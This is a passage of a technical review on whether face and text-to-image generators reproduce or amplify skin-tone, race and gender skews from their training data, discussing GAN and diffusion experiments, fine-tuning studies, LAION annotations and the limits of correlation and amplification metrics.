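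But generated faces can be harder to classify than photographs. Teo and colleagues had people label about 9,000 images from each of two GANs. For one generator, the gender share estimated by a classifier with about 97 per cent accuracy was still off by 4.98 per cent of the true value. The same relative error here would be 2.9 points, or about a third of the rise. Classifier error therefore casts doubt on the exact figure, but probably not on the direction of the change.

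Perera and Patel next trained models on subsets of 300 to 10,000 faces, half Black and half White. The diffusion models produced mostly White faces, and the imbalance was most extreme with 5,000 and 10,000 training images. StyleGAN2-ADA models trained on subsets of the same sizes stayed close to an even split. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023), a later paper on reducing bias in diffusion models, summarises this as amplification on both balanced and imbalanced datasets, but "drift" is a better word for the result on a balanced dataset, which has no skew to amplify. Drift is in some ways a more serious finding, because unequal numbers in the training set cannot explain the unequal output.

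One suggested cause is that diffusion models trained on few images sometimes copy individual training pictures. Perera and Patel observed that some pictures recurred more often than others, which can unbalance the output even if the training set is balanced. This explanation is plausible for the model trained on 300 faces, but it does not explain why the racial imbalance was worst with the larger subsets, where copying was less common.

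The diffusion models with the most extreme racial drift were also poor imitations of their training data in other respects. Researchers often measure the quality of such models with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistical features of generated and real images; lower values are better. When trained on 10,000 racially balanced faces, the diffusion model scored 97 on White faces and 89 on Black faces, while the GAN scored 18 and 17. A diffusion model trained on a gender-balanced subset of the same size, also from FairFace, scored about 48, so training seems to have gone much better in some runs than in others.

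Diffusion models trained on balanced subsets of FFHQ generated more women than men at 300 and 10,000 images, more men at 1,000, and nearly equal numbers at 700 and 5,000. These reversals look like variation between training runs. The racial drift was always towards White faces, so chance is a less likely explanation for it, but measuring the size of the effect would require repeated training at each dataset size.

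### Smaller shifts on CelebA

In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models and BigGAN, a GAN from 2018, on CelebA. They applied the same classifier to 10,000 generated faces and to held-out real photographs, so that many of its errors would affect both sets equally. They then compared how often each of CelebA's labelled attributes appeared in the two sets.

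The shifts were small. The large diffusion model's average shift fell to 0.71 points for fairly clear-cut attributes, including eyeglasses, baldness and being male, and to 3.25 points for attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as youth, smiling and full lips. BigGAN shifted considerably more than the large diffusion model, although its images were of similar quality. Perera and Patel ranked GANs and diffusion models in the opposite order.

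Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of attribute by where the classifier's cutoff falls. The classifier gives each face a score and counts every score above t as a yes. If the generator raises all scores by a small amount δ, the share of yeses rises by the proportion of faces that had scores between t − δ and t. This hardly changes the share of faces classified as wearing glasses, because few faces score near that cutoff, but it changes the share classified as young much more, because many do.

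Skin tone varies continuously, and many faces lie close to the border between light and dark. On the bell-curve assumption used above, about 3 per cent of FFHQ's faces lie within any one-point interval of L* near the threshold of 60. A generator that made every face one point darker, a change hardly anyone would notice, would therefore reduce the share of light faces by about 3 percentage points. P2's fall of 0.96 percentage points would require a darkening of only a third of a point of L*. By a similar calculation, its rise of 1.5 percentage points in red faces would require a change in hue of less than one degree. Slight differences in how the software located skin in photographs and in generated pictures could cause shifts of this size.

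CelebA has a label for pale skin, which falls in the clear-cut group, where the shifts were smaller. This is weak evidence about skin tone. The label marks only an uncommon extreme, so few faces lie near its cutoff. The classifier was also poor at recognising pale skin. About four in ten of the faces it called pale lacked the label, and it missed about four in ten of the faces that had it. An audit of this kind could easily miss a change among people with medium or dark skin.

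### What the discriminator rewards

If a generator's output has a different mix of faces from its training data, the cause must lie in the training or the sampling. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) looked for such a cause in StyleGAN3's discriminator, the network that scores images for how real they look. They used an official model trained on FFHQ to score every photograph in that dataset.

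The discriminator gave higher scores to brighter photographs and to lighter and redder skin. Human raters classified 74 per cent of the 100 highest-scoring faces as white and none as Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest. In a second set of about 1,000 faces from an image search, Black men with long hair received the lowest scores. How common a feature is in FFHQ does not by itself explain the scores, because very bright photographs, the reddest images and pink hair are all rare in the dataset but scored highly.

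The StyleGAN3 faces that Thong and colleagues measured were not lighter or redder than FFHQ faces by a statistically significant margin. This result conflicts with Grissom and colleagues' argument that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator because the generator learns from the discriminator's scores. It does not directly contradict their data, because they scored existing photographs and did not measure the generator's output.

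The theory of GANs suggests why the inference may fail. In the original design, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score:

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Here p_data(x) is how common such images are among the real ones, and p_gen(x) is how common they are among the generated ones. If light, reddish faces are 60 per cent of the photographs and 50 per cent of the output, they score 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, and training pushes the generator to make more of them. If the shares are equal, the score is 0.5, so a higher score means that the generator makes too few images of that kind. Real discriminators fall well short of this ideal, and high scores for pink hair are probably a quirk of the network. Still, a trained discriminator's scores are a poor guide to the skin tones that the trained generator produces.

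GANs sometimes alter the proportions in their training data. *RepFair-GAN* (2022) describes a GAN trained on photographs of house numbers, half of them artificially darkened. Of the images it generated, 60 per cent were darkened. The paper links the imbalance to the darkened images' stronger influence on the discriminator during training. Maluleke and colleagues mention earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which popular GANs exaggerated skews in gender and skin tone. The result from Maluleke and colleagues, and StyleGAN3's on FFHQ, show that well-trained face GANs can preserve the mix in their training data, but they don't show that every GAN will.

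### Why the results conflict

The choice between a GAN and a diffusion model cannot fully explain why some generators amplify the bias in their training data. In these studies, GANs generally replicated their data and diffusion models generally amplified its bias, but BigGAN and P2 were exceptions. Perera and Patel built their diffusion models on a lighter version of the network introduced in the P2 paper, yet the share of White faces rose by 8.5 points in their study, while P2 nearly replicated the skin tones in its training data.

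Model size and the quality of training probably matter more. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller diffusion model shifted attributes about as much as BigGAN did, and much more than the large diffusion model, even though its images were only slightly worse. Perera and Patel's light network, trained on a single graphics card with fewer than half as many faces as FFHQ contains, may have had the same weakness. The sampler, the procedure that removes noise step by step, can also contribute. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) found that a coarse sampler roughly doubled the imbalance between classes in a model trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles.

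Theory gives some reason to expect drift even when the training set has equal numbers of each group. According to *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026), how quickly a diffusion model learns a class depends on how varied the class is as well as how many examples it has. When one class is much rarer, the model can settle on it only late in the removal of noise. If FairFace's photographs of Black and White people differ in lighting, background or sharpness, a model trained on equal numbers of each could still learn one group better. Nobody has tested whether this happened in Perera and Patel's experiment.

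Thong and colleagues measured skin colour, while Maluleke and colleagues and Perera and Patel counted perceived race. If a generator replaced ten Black faces with an L* of 45 with ten tanned White faces with an L* of 55, the racial mix would change substantially, but the share of dark faces would stay the same because both values count as dark. A generator could also lighten every face slightly without changing the racial mix. P2's slight darkening is therefore compatible with the other diffusion model's drift towards White faces, and neither result can substitute for the other.

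*Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models* (2023) examines GANs and diffusion models trained on FFHQ or CelebA. All of them mostly produced faces classified as white, with shares above 80 per cent among the CelebA models, which confirms that skewed output is common across designs. Determining whether a generator has replicated or amplified the skew in its training data also requires a count of the training faces by the same classifier.

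The strongest causal evidence is still the experiment with three racial mixes, which shows that changing who is in the training set can change who appears in the output, almost in proportion. The data are not the only influence, since output drifted from the balance of balanced datasets and truncation also had an effect. The evidence is less direct for skin tone, because none of these experiments varied measured skin colour while holding the rest of the training fixed. StyleGAN3 and P2 matched the tones of one dataset, but they would need to be trained on a second dataset with a different range of tones to show that their output follows the training data.

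A text-to-image model learns which pictures go with which words, so it could appear to amplify bias even if it reproduced its training data perfectly. Suppose 30 per cent of all the people in a web collection have dark skin, but only 10 per cent of those captioned just "a person" do. A model that had learned this data perfectly would answer the prompt "a person" with 10 per cent dark-skinned people, which would look like amplification when compared with the whole collection.

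## Experiments that fine-tune text-to-image models on chosen faces

Fine-tuning lets researchers change what a text-to-image model learns about faces without repeating its original training. The model starts with the weights from that training instead of random ones, so its output reflects both the original images and the new ones.

Researchers often freeze the original weights and train only a small correction to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a table of weights W:

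W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it contains about 1.6 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the two tables that make up the correction contain only about 41,000 numbers in total.

### One skin tone at a time

*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of skin tone. The team wrote roughly 89,000 prompts by combining 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with various ages, genders and settings, and used Stable Diffusion XL to make a picture for each. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, then classified the skin of the people pictured as light, medium or dark. The team fine-tuned separate copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 on pictures of each tone and on a balanced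 mixture, then tested every copy with 340 prompts that named no ethnicity or gender, making ten images per prompt.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Light output | Medium output | Dark output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| 11,900 light | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| 11,900 medium | 66% | 32% | 1% |
| 11,900 dark | 13% | 6% | 81% |
| 35,600 of all three | 39% | 26% | 34% |

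The three single-tone copies started from the same model and were fine-tuned on the same number of pictures, yet the share of dark-skinned people in their output ranged from 1 to 81 per cent. BLIP-2 also labelled the output, and its skin-tone labels matched human labels for only 63.4 per cent of 750 images. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but labelling errors cannot plausibly explain such a large gap. The sets also differed in other ways, since some prompts asked for "ethnic clothes", but skin tone is the obvious explanation.

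When Maluleke and colleagues trained face generators from scratch on three racial mixes, the output followed the proportions of the training pictures. Here it did not, and fine-tuning on medium skin alone still left two-thirds of the output light. The effect of the earlier training may have persisted, or BLIP-2 may have mislabelled many light-skinned people as medium when it selected the pictures, in which case the model learned light skin from the "medium" set.

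### The words in the captions

Captions also affected the result. Before fine-tuning, 91 per cent of the people that Stable Diffusion XL drew for the test prompts had light skin and 8 per cent had dark skin. When Esposito and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the balanced set with captions that named ethnicity and gender, the light-skinned share fell only to 79 per cent. When they instead used captions without those words, it fell to 48 per cent and the dark-skinned share rose to 41 per cent.

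The pictures were the same, so the difference must come from the captions or from chance variation between training runs. If a picture of a dark-skinned doctor is captioned "a Nigerian doctor", the network can associate the dark skin with "Nigerian" and leave what it generates for "doctor" unchanged, whereas the caption "a doctor" links the dark skin to "doctor" itself. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every result. When Esposito and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on all 89,000 pictures, the model trained with captions that named ethnicity and gender produced more dark-skinned people (32 per cent) than the model trained with captions that did not (18 per cent).

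Stable Diffusion XL generated all the fine-tuning images, so it could already draw dark-skinned people when a prompt named a suitable ethnicity. The skew appeared when prompts didn't specify ethnicity. Fine-tuning on these images nearly halved the share of light skin without adding new photographs of dark-skinned people.

### Asking for a particular tone

Lu tested whether models generate the skin tone specified in a prompt. Each prompt named one of TrueSkin's six tones and varied details such as hairstyle, clothing, lighting and background. Human annotators judged 1,200 images per model. Stable Diffusion XL produced the specified tone 61.1 per cent of the time, Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo 57.5 per cent and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev 56.1 per cent. Stable Diffusion XL often generated brown skin when the prompt specified dark skin, while FLUX.1-dev did worst with the lighter tones.

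Other words in the prompt also affected skin tone. FLUX.1-dev drew pale skin in only 49 of the 200 images that should have had it. It did so in 33 of the 40 images whose prompts mentioned things like snow or night, but in only 16 of the other 160. Prompts that mentioned braided hair tended to produce deeper skin even when they asked for pale skin. Lu attributes both effects to associations in the training data, which is a reasonable guess, although the experiment did not examine those data. Moonlight and snow may also have made people look paler to the annotators.

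Lu then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on TrueSkin's 7,299 images with a rank-16 LoRA. Accuracy rose from 61.1 per cent to 63.1 per cent after 400 training steps and 64.8 per cent after 800, and the average squared error, measured in steps between the six tones, fell by a fifth. The total gain in accuracy was 44 more correct images out of 1,200. Chance alone could produce a difference of almost 4 points between two independent samples of that size, so the improvement is uncertain, though reusing the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Lu shows one example in which fine-tuning weakened the influence of other details, but does not repeat the counts for snow and braids.

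FLUX.1-dev generated most of the images that Lu used for fine-tuning, including 1,563 of the 1,701 pictures of dark skin. More importantly for the claim about biased datasets, Lu measured how well models follow requests for a skin tone, not which tones they draw by default. A model could draw every requested tone perfectly and still draw light-skinned people whenever the prompt named no tone.

### Changing the output without choosing new faces

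Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, changed a model's default racial mix by setting a target for its output. Their program generates a batch of images for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the race of each face. The program then finds the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to the target and adjusts the model to make them. Penalties discourage it from altering the rest of the picture or producing unrealistic faces. The realism penalty for race compares each face with its closest match in FairFace, but the researchers choose the target mix rather than taking it from that dataset.

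They used this method to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the average difference in share between each pair of four groups: Black, Indian, Asian, and a combined group of White, Middle Eastern and Latino people. It is 0 if the shares are equal and 0.5 if everyone belongs to one group. The original model scored 0.42, which is about the score for shares of 86, 6, 5 and 3 per cent. After fine-tuning for race it scored 0.12, which could mean shares of 35, 30, 20 and 15 per cent. Even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.06, because chance usually makes the shares slightly uneven in a sample of 80 images per prompt.

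The score fell less, from 0.39 to 0.30, for more elaborate prompts taken from web captions. When Shen and colleagues trained on a wider range of prompts, the score for general descriptions of people fell from 0.36 to 0.13. These results concern race, and the combined group alone spans a wide range of skin tones.

To reduce racial bias, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the text encoder, so the unchanged image-generating network must already have been able to produce a much more varied group of people. *LightFair* (2025) also reduces bias through the text encoder, in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1, and *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) proposes another method for gender and race. Both papers classify people by race rather than skin tone.

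Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, targeted skin tone. They had Stable Diffusion v2 generate 16 images per prompt and rewarded it for spreading them evenly over four tones, as judged by a classifier. On portraits of 100 occupations, the distance from an even spread fell modestly, from 0.556 to 0.453. If the three less common tones had equal shares, the most common tone's share would have fallen from about 73 to 64 per cent.

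The same researchers also fine-tuned the model to score higher on ImageReward, a program trained on people's judgements of which generated images are better. Averaged over their test sets, this raised the distance from 0.567 to 0.659, equivalent on the same assumption to the most common tone's share rising from 74 to 82 per cent. The distance does not show whether skin became lighter or darker. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that non-white faces commonly became white after fine-tuning with PickScore, another model of human preferences. The skin tones in a finished product's images may therefore depend partly on raters' preferences, as well as on the photographs the model first learned from.

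### Generated pictures as training data

Later models will train on some of the generated images spreading across the web, and a skew could grow with each generation. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) simulated the first round by replacing between 20 and 100 per cent of the photographs in two captioned datasets with images that Stable Diffusion v1.5 made from the same captions. They then trained OpenCLIP on about 2.8 million image-text pairs from one dataset and two captioning models on the other.

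Generated images did not consistently amplify bias. The gap between how well OpenCLIP found pictures of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people stayed the same on one test set and fluctuated on another. For the captioning models, Chen and colleagues measured how much easier it was to guess a person's skin tone from the model's captions than from the dataset's captions, after masking words that revealed skin tone. This measure rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one model as generated images replaced all the photographs, but began and ended at 2.2 in the other.

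One possible reason is that the photographs were already about as skewed as their replacements. In the validation set of the dataset used for OpenCLIP, 3,166 images showed lighter-skinned people and 318 showed darker-skinned people. None of the models trained in this experiment generates images, but OpenCLIP is indirectly relevant to image generation because Stable Diffusion v2.1 uses a version of it to encode prompts.

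In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on the output of the one before. One gender eventually disappeared from the output of a chain that began with CelebA. A chain that began with FairFace kept its balance of groups, but the images deteriorated badly. Mixing in an equal share of real data greatly slowed the decline.

The two experiments are compatible because their designs differed. Chen and colleagues ran a single round and kept the original captions, which held the subject matter steady, while Wyllie and colleagues ran several rounds, and errors accumulated with no captions to correct them. Taori and Hashimoto argue in *Data Feedback Loops* that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A generator that reproduces the skin tones in its training data should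 add little skew per round, while one that shifts them slightly could add a little more skew each round.

Within about five generations, the images in the CelebA and FairFace chains were no longer useful for training a classifier, so the disappearance of one gender was part of a general breakdown. In language models, however, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that demographic disparities increased while ordinary measures of quality were still stable or improving. Neither image study tracked skin tone in the output of a text-to-image model, so neither can show whether training on generated images narrows such a model's range of skin tones. *Nepotistically Trained Generative-AI Models Collapse* (2023) describes repeatedly retraining Stable Diffusion v2.1 on its own faces, starting with images based on 900 FFHQ portraits balanced by gender, race and age. However, the prompts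 for those starting images named all three traits, so they were not unmarked.

### From fine-tuning back to the original training

Esposito and colleagues changed a model's training images so that it generated mostly dark-skinned people instead of mostly light-skinned people. Training data can therefore cause a skew as large as the one in Stable Diffusion. The experiment does not prove that training data caused Stable Diffusion's skew, because an intervention can remove a skew without acting on its cause. Altering a text encoder or rewarding certain outputs can also shift the mix of people.

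The experiments give even weaker evidence about face datasets than about training data in general. FFHQ's 70,000 portraits would make up only 0.003 per cent of LAION-5B's English image-text pairs, even if all of them were included. The single-tone experiments, by contrast, used only the chosen pictures in the last phase of training, and the published settings imply that the model trained on each about eight times. The size of the effect therefore cannot be assumed to be the same when those pictures are mixed with billions of others.

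The fine-tuning results apply more directly to developers who finish a model by training it on a small, hand-picked set of attractive images, a practice Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues mention. If most people in such a set had light skin, the finished model could well generate more light-skinned people than a model trained on the web data alone.

A direct test of the claim would be to train a text-to-image model from scratch on a captioned face dataset. Researchers have built models of roughly this kind. *Text2FaceGAN* (2019) turned CelebA's attribute labels into sentences and trained a GAN on them. *FTGAN* (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2019) trained a text encoder and an image generator together on a new set of captioned faces. *Conditional Image Generation and Manipulation for User-Specified Content* (2020) wrote ten captions for each of 30,000 celebrity portraits, but fine-tuned an existing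 StyleGAN. *Towards High-Fidelity Text-Guided 3D Face Generation and Manipulation Using only Images* (2023) combined captioned celebrity portraits with uncaptioned FFHQ faces. This research has focused on image quality and on how well faces match their descriptions, and no published study appears to have measured the skin tones such a model produces.

CelebA's forty labels include pale skin but no other skin tone, so captions built from them can describe pale skin but not dark skin. A better design would train the same model separately on two versions of FFHQ with different mixes of skin tone, leave skin tone out of every caption, and compare the faces the two models generate for "a photo of a person".

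## Statistical links between web-scale training data and outputs

Ideally, researchers would test whether training data caused Stable Diffusion's skin-tone skew by training the model several times on versions of the data that differ only in skin tone. They can do this with a face generator, but a deployed text-to-image model learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web images or more, and few groups can afford to train one repeatedly. Chen and colleagues, for example, lacked the computing power to train on LAION-400M or LAION-5B when they studied how generated images affect later models. They used about 1/130 as much data as OpenAI used for CLIP.

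Researchers usually compare counts instead of changing the model. For a word such as "engineer", they count who appears in the training pictures whose captions contain it, then who appears in the pictures the model generates for it. They repeat this for many words and look for a statistical link between the two sets of counts.

### The people in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the 91 per cent of the dataset that they could still download. They used a detection program to draw a box around each person, then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. In a manual check of 200 images, 82.5 per cent were correct, 10 per cent had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5 per cent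 had a person without a box.

Race was harder to label. The team searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, sampled a million people for each of seven groups, and had three multimodal models label them. They kept a picture only if all three labels matched the group that the search term suggested, which left 33.5 per cent of the Black sample but only 2.7 per cent of the Latino sample. They then trained a classifier on these pictures, with "unclear" as an eighth label, and ran it on the whole dataset. The classifier was right on 87 per cent of held-out pictures, but those had passed the same agreement test, so they were unusually clear-cut.

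Two people also labelled 648 ordinary pictures from the dataset. To compare their labels with the classifier's, Girrbach and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the humans and 0.654 between the two humans. If all eight labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5 per cent, and these values would correspond to agreement on about 68 and 70 per cent of the pictures. The classifier therefore agrees with a person about as well as two people agree with each other, which reflects the vagueness of perceived race as much as the classifier's quality. Gender was much easier to classify. The gender classifier was 97.2 per cent accurate and never confused men with women in the human check.

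The classifier labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear" for race. It labelled about 28 per cent of all boxes White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. White people were therefore more than half of those it assigned a race. Their true share could be higher, because in the test pictures the classifier mislabelled White people as "unclear" more often than other groups. But on the full dataset, its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, so it may have undercounted Black people as well.

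These counts are consistent with LAION containing mostly light-skinned people, but they do not measure skin tone. The seven groups mix skin colour (Black and White) with geography (Southeast Asian, for example) and ethnicity (Latino).

### Crime words and negative captions

The captions also associate some groups with crime more than others. Girrbach and colleagues compared the racial make-up of images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with that of the whole dataset. The Middle Eastern share was 206 per cent higher among these images and the Black share 51 per cent higher, while the White and East Asian shares were both 22 per cent lower. The Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian shares were between 13 and 20 per cent higher. These differences are relative, so a group making up 10 per cent of the dataset would make up about 15 per cent of these images if its share rose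 by 51 per cent.

They also scored the captions for positive and negative language, leaving out neutral ones. Forty per cent of the remaining captions for images of Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest proportion of any group. Captions for images of men were negative more often than those for images of women (33 against 21 per cent).

A criminal record is one of the 93 stigmatised identities, so these associations could influence what a model generates when a prompt mentions one. But matching words is imprecise. The word list includes "battery", "warrant" and "hacker", which also have innocent meanings, and a caption with the word "homicide" may accompany a picture of a detective or a victim. The analysis also does not compare the racial make-up of those pictures with that of the images a model generates for the same words.

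### Predicting output from the data

Girrbach and colleagues did make that comparison for gender. They took thousands of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they selected the captioned images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 images per word that showed exactly one person of recognisable gender. A straight line predicting the share of women in the output from their share in the data accounted for 64 per cent of the variance for version 1.1 and 63 per cent for version 1.4. For CLIP, they measured how much closer each word lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men in the model's numerical space. The variance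 explained ranged from 57 to 71 per cent, depending on which pictures they used. The paper summarises these results as 60 to 70 per cent of gender bias.

"Variance explained", or R², compares the line's errors with the total variation in the output:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the output for a word, ŷ is the line's prediction and ȳ is the average output over all words. The following invented example gives the share of women for five occupations in some training data and in the output of three models:

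| Occupation | Training data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemist | 30% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Journalist | 50% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Librarian | 70% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Nurse | 90% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| R² | | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Model A's output averages 42 per cent, and the squared distances from that average add up to 2,680. The best-fitting line, ŷ = 9.5 + 0.65x, predicts 16, 29, 42, 55 and 68 per cent, and its squared errors add up to 990. R² is therefore 1 − 990/2,680, or 0.63, which means the line's total squared error is 63 per cent lower than if we guessed the average every time. This does not show that the data caused 63 per cent of the model's bias. The line can also be inaccurate for a particular word, and for journalists it is off by 22 points.

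Models B and C have a perfect R², but neither reproduces its training data. Model B's share of women is 10 percentage points lower than the data's for every occupation, and Model C exaggerates every departure from an even split by a quarter. R² measures how well differences between words in the data correspond to those in the outputs, and a shift that affects all words equally does not change it. A model that made everyone's skin 10 L* points lighter than in its training images could also score 1.00. A high R² for skin tone would therefore not show whether an unmarked prompt such as "a photo of a person" produces lighter skin than the matching training data.

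The correlation of 0.80 does not identify the cause. It covers too many words to be a coincidence, and the output cannot have influenced the older training pictures. But Stable Diffusion's output could correlate with LAION partly because its text encoder, CLIP, had learned similar associations between words and gender elsewhere. OpenAI also built CLIP's training corpus from the web, where many of the same associations presumably occur. The labels came from LAION-400M, whereas Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, though Girrbach and colleagues expected the two datasets to be similar.

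The unexplained third of the variance has sources other than the model, including sampling noise. With 100 images per word, a true share of 50 per cent could easily come out as 41 or 59. Some of the rest may come from indirect associations, where a word picks up a gender from other words that often appear with it. The relationship also seems to be curved. Girrbach and colleagues suspect an S-shape, with the model pushing moderate imbalances towards the extremes, and they found many words whose images showed mostly women in the data but mostly men in the output. However, fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points.

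The correlation between LAION and CLIP was also much weaker within narrow sets of words. It was positive but low for 59 crime words and 42 personality traits. Names of illnesses and social disadvantages are another narrow set, so a correlation that holds across thousands of social roles might be weak for the 93 stigmatised identities.

For race, Girrbach and colleagues call their results inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The figure of 60 to 70 per cent therefore applies only to gender. They suggest studying race in controlled settings with rebalanced data. They did not measure skin tone.

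### When captions do not resemble prompts

Comparing a model with its data also requires a decision about which training pictures are relevant. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show how much depends on that decision. They studied gender in 62 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation they sampled 500 training images whose captions contained the word, and generated 500 images with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as:

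A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. If T is 25 per cent for engineers and G is 10 per cent, they are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

Across all occupations and prompts, version 1.4 seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 points. But 59.5 per cent of the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did, and captions did so more often when the gender was unusual for the job. For mechanics, the caption stated the gender in 68 per cent of pictures of women, compared with 30 per cent of pictures of men.

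In the engineer example, women make up 40 per cent of the pictures whose captions mention gender, 10 per cent of those whose captions do not, and 25 per cent of the two groups combined. A prompt that mentions no gender resembles only the captions in the second group, so a model that had learned its data perfectly would generate 10 per cent women. This looks like amplification by 15 percentage points if the baseline is the combined 25 per cent, but there is no amplification relative to the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

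Training captions and prompts differ in more than their gender words. Captions with the word "president" often refer to the head of a company or a sports team, whereas the model generates images of national leaders for "a photo of the face of a president". Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, using a separate language model to measure similarity.

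| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Random captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared, even though the generated images were the same in every row. The remaining amplification varied by prompt. For version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone, which could be chance, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" someone, which is more than chance could explain.

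When the training captions were used as prompts, amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the model's amplification, because a caption such as "female mechanic" practically specifies the gender to generate. For captions with gender words, the generated gender matched the training image 98 per cent of the time. For captions without them, amplification was 2.05 points, a better guide to how faithfully the model reproduces its data.

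The averages leave out occupations that leaned towards women in the data and towards men in the output, or the reverse. Girrbach and colleagues found many such reversals, so the method may omit some of the largest discrepancies between data and output. The result also does not excuse the images, since a short prompt still produces a skewed set of engineers; the skew was already in the relevant part of the data. Later papers can miss this qualification. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026), for instance, cites the study as evidence that model training amplifies bias.

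### Finding training pictures by their content

In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to search the English part of LAION-5B for images matching the description "A photo of the face of a firefighter" and equivalent descriptions for about 150 other occupations. They found 1.83 million images. They then used the same descriptions as prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and ran the same FairFace-trained gender classifier on the retrieved and generated images.

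The generated images were more skewed than the training images for 56 per cent of occupations and less skewed for 22 per cent. For the remaining 22 per cent, the two shares were within 4 points of each other. The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), reports a sample of 250 generated images per occupation. At that sample size, chance alone can move a share near 50 per cent by about 6 points, so some occupations will be in the wrong category. However, random error alone would not produce more than twice as many increases as decreases.

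The caption problem remains even when the search and the prompt use the same text. The search matched the text to what the pictures showed, so it would also have returned a woman whose caption read "female firefighter", and the comparison may overstate amplification for the reason Seshadri and colleagues give. CLIP could also have caused the opposite error. If it scores men as more typical firefighters, the search returns too many men, which makes the data look more skewed than they are and hides some amplification. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's bias may have affected the search, and they set a low similarity threshold to limit the effect. They also noticed many stock photographs among the results.

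Friedrich and colleagues also tested CLIP. Its representations of pictures of men were closer to those of science and engineering, and those of women were closer to the arts and caregiving. For science versus arts, the effect size was 0.63, and it rose to 1.48 when the men were White and the women Black. The second comparison changes race and gender together, so it cannot separate their effects. Both comparisons test CLIP's image encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. They conclude that they cannot attribute the gap between data and output to any one component.

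*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines only how the output for "lawyer" changes with the sampling settings. It does not compare that output with the training data, and describes the baseline for gender bias in LAION-5B as complex to estimate because prompts differ from training captions.

### Repeating the analysis for skin tone

The mismatch could be at least as large for skin tone as for gender. In LAION-400M, about 602,000 images of people have captions that mention India or "Indian", almost as many as mention the United States (603,000). Many of the people in the India images presumably have brown skin, but a model can learn to associate brown skin with "Indian" and not with "person". To find captions that resemble an unmarked prompt, researchers would have to exclude any that contain a nationality, an ethnic term, a place name or, in many cases, a personal name, since these can hint at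 skin tone without mentioning it. Filtering by gender is simpler because captions often state it outright.

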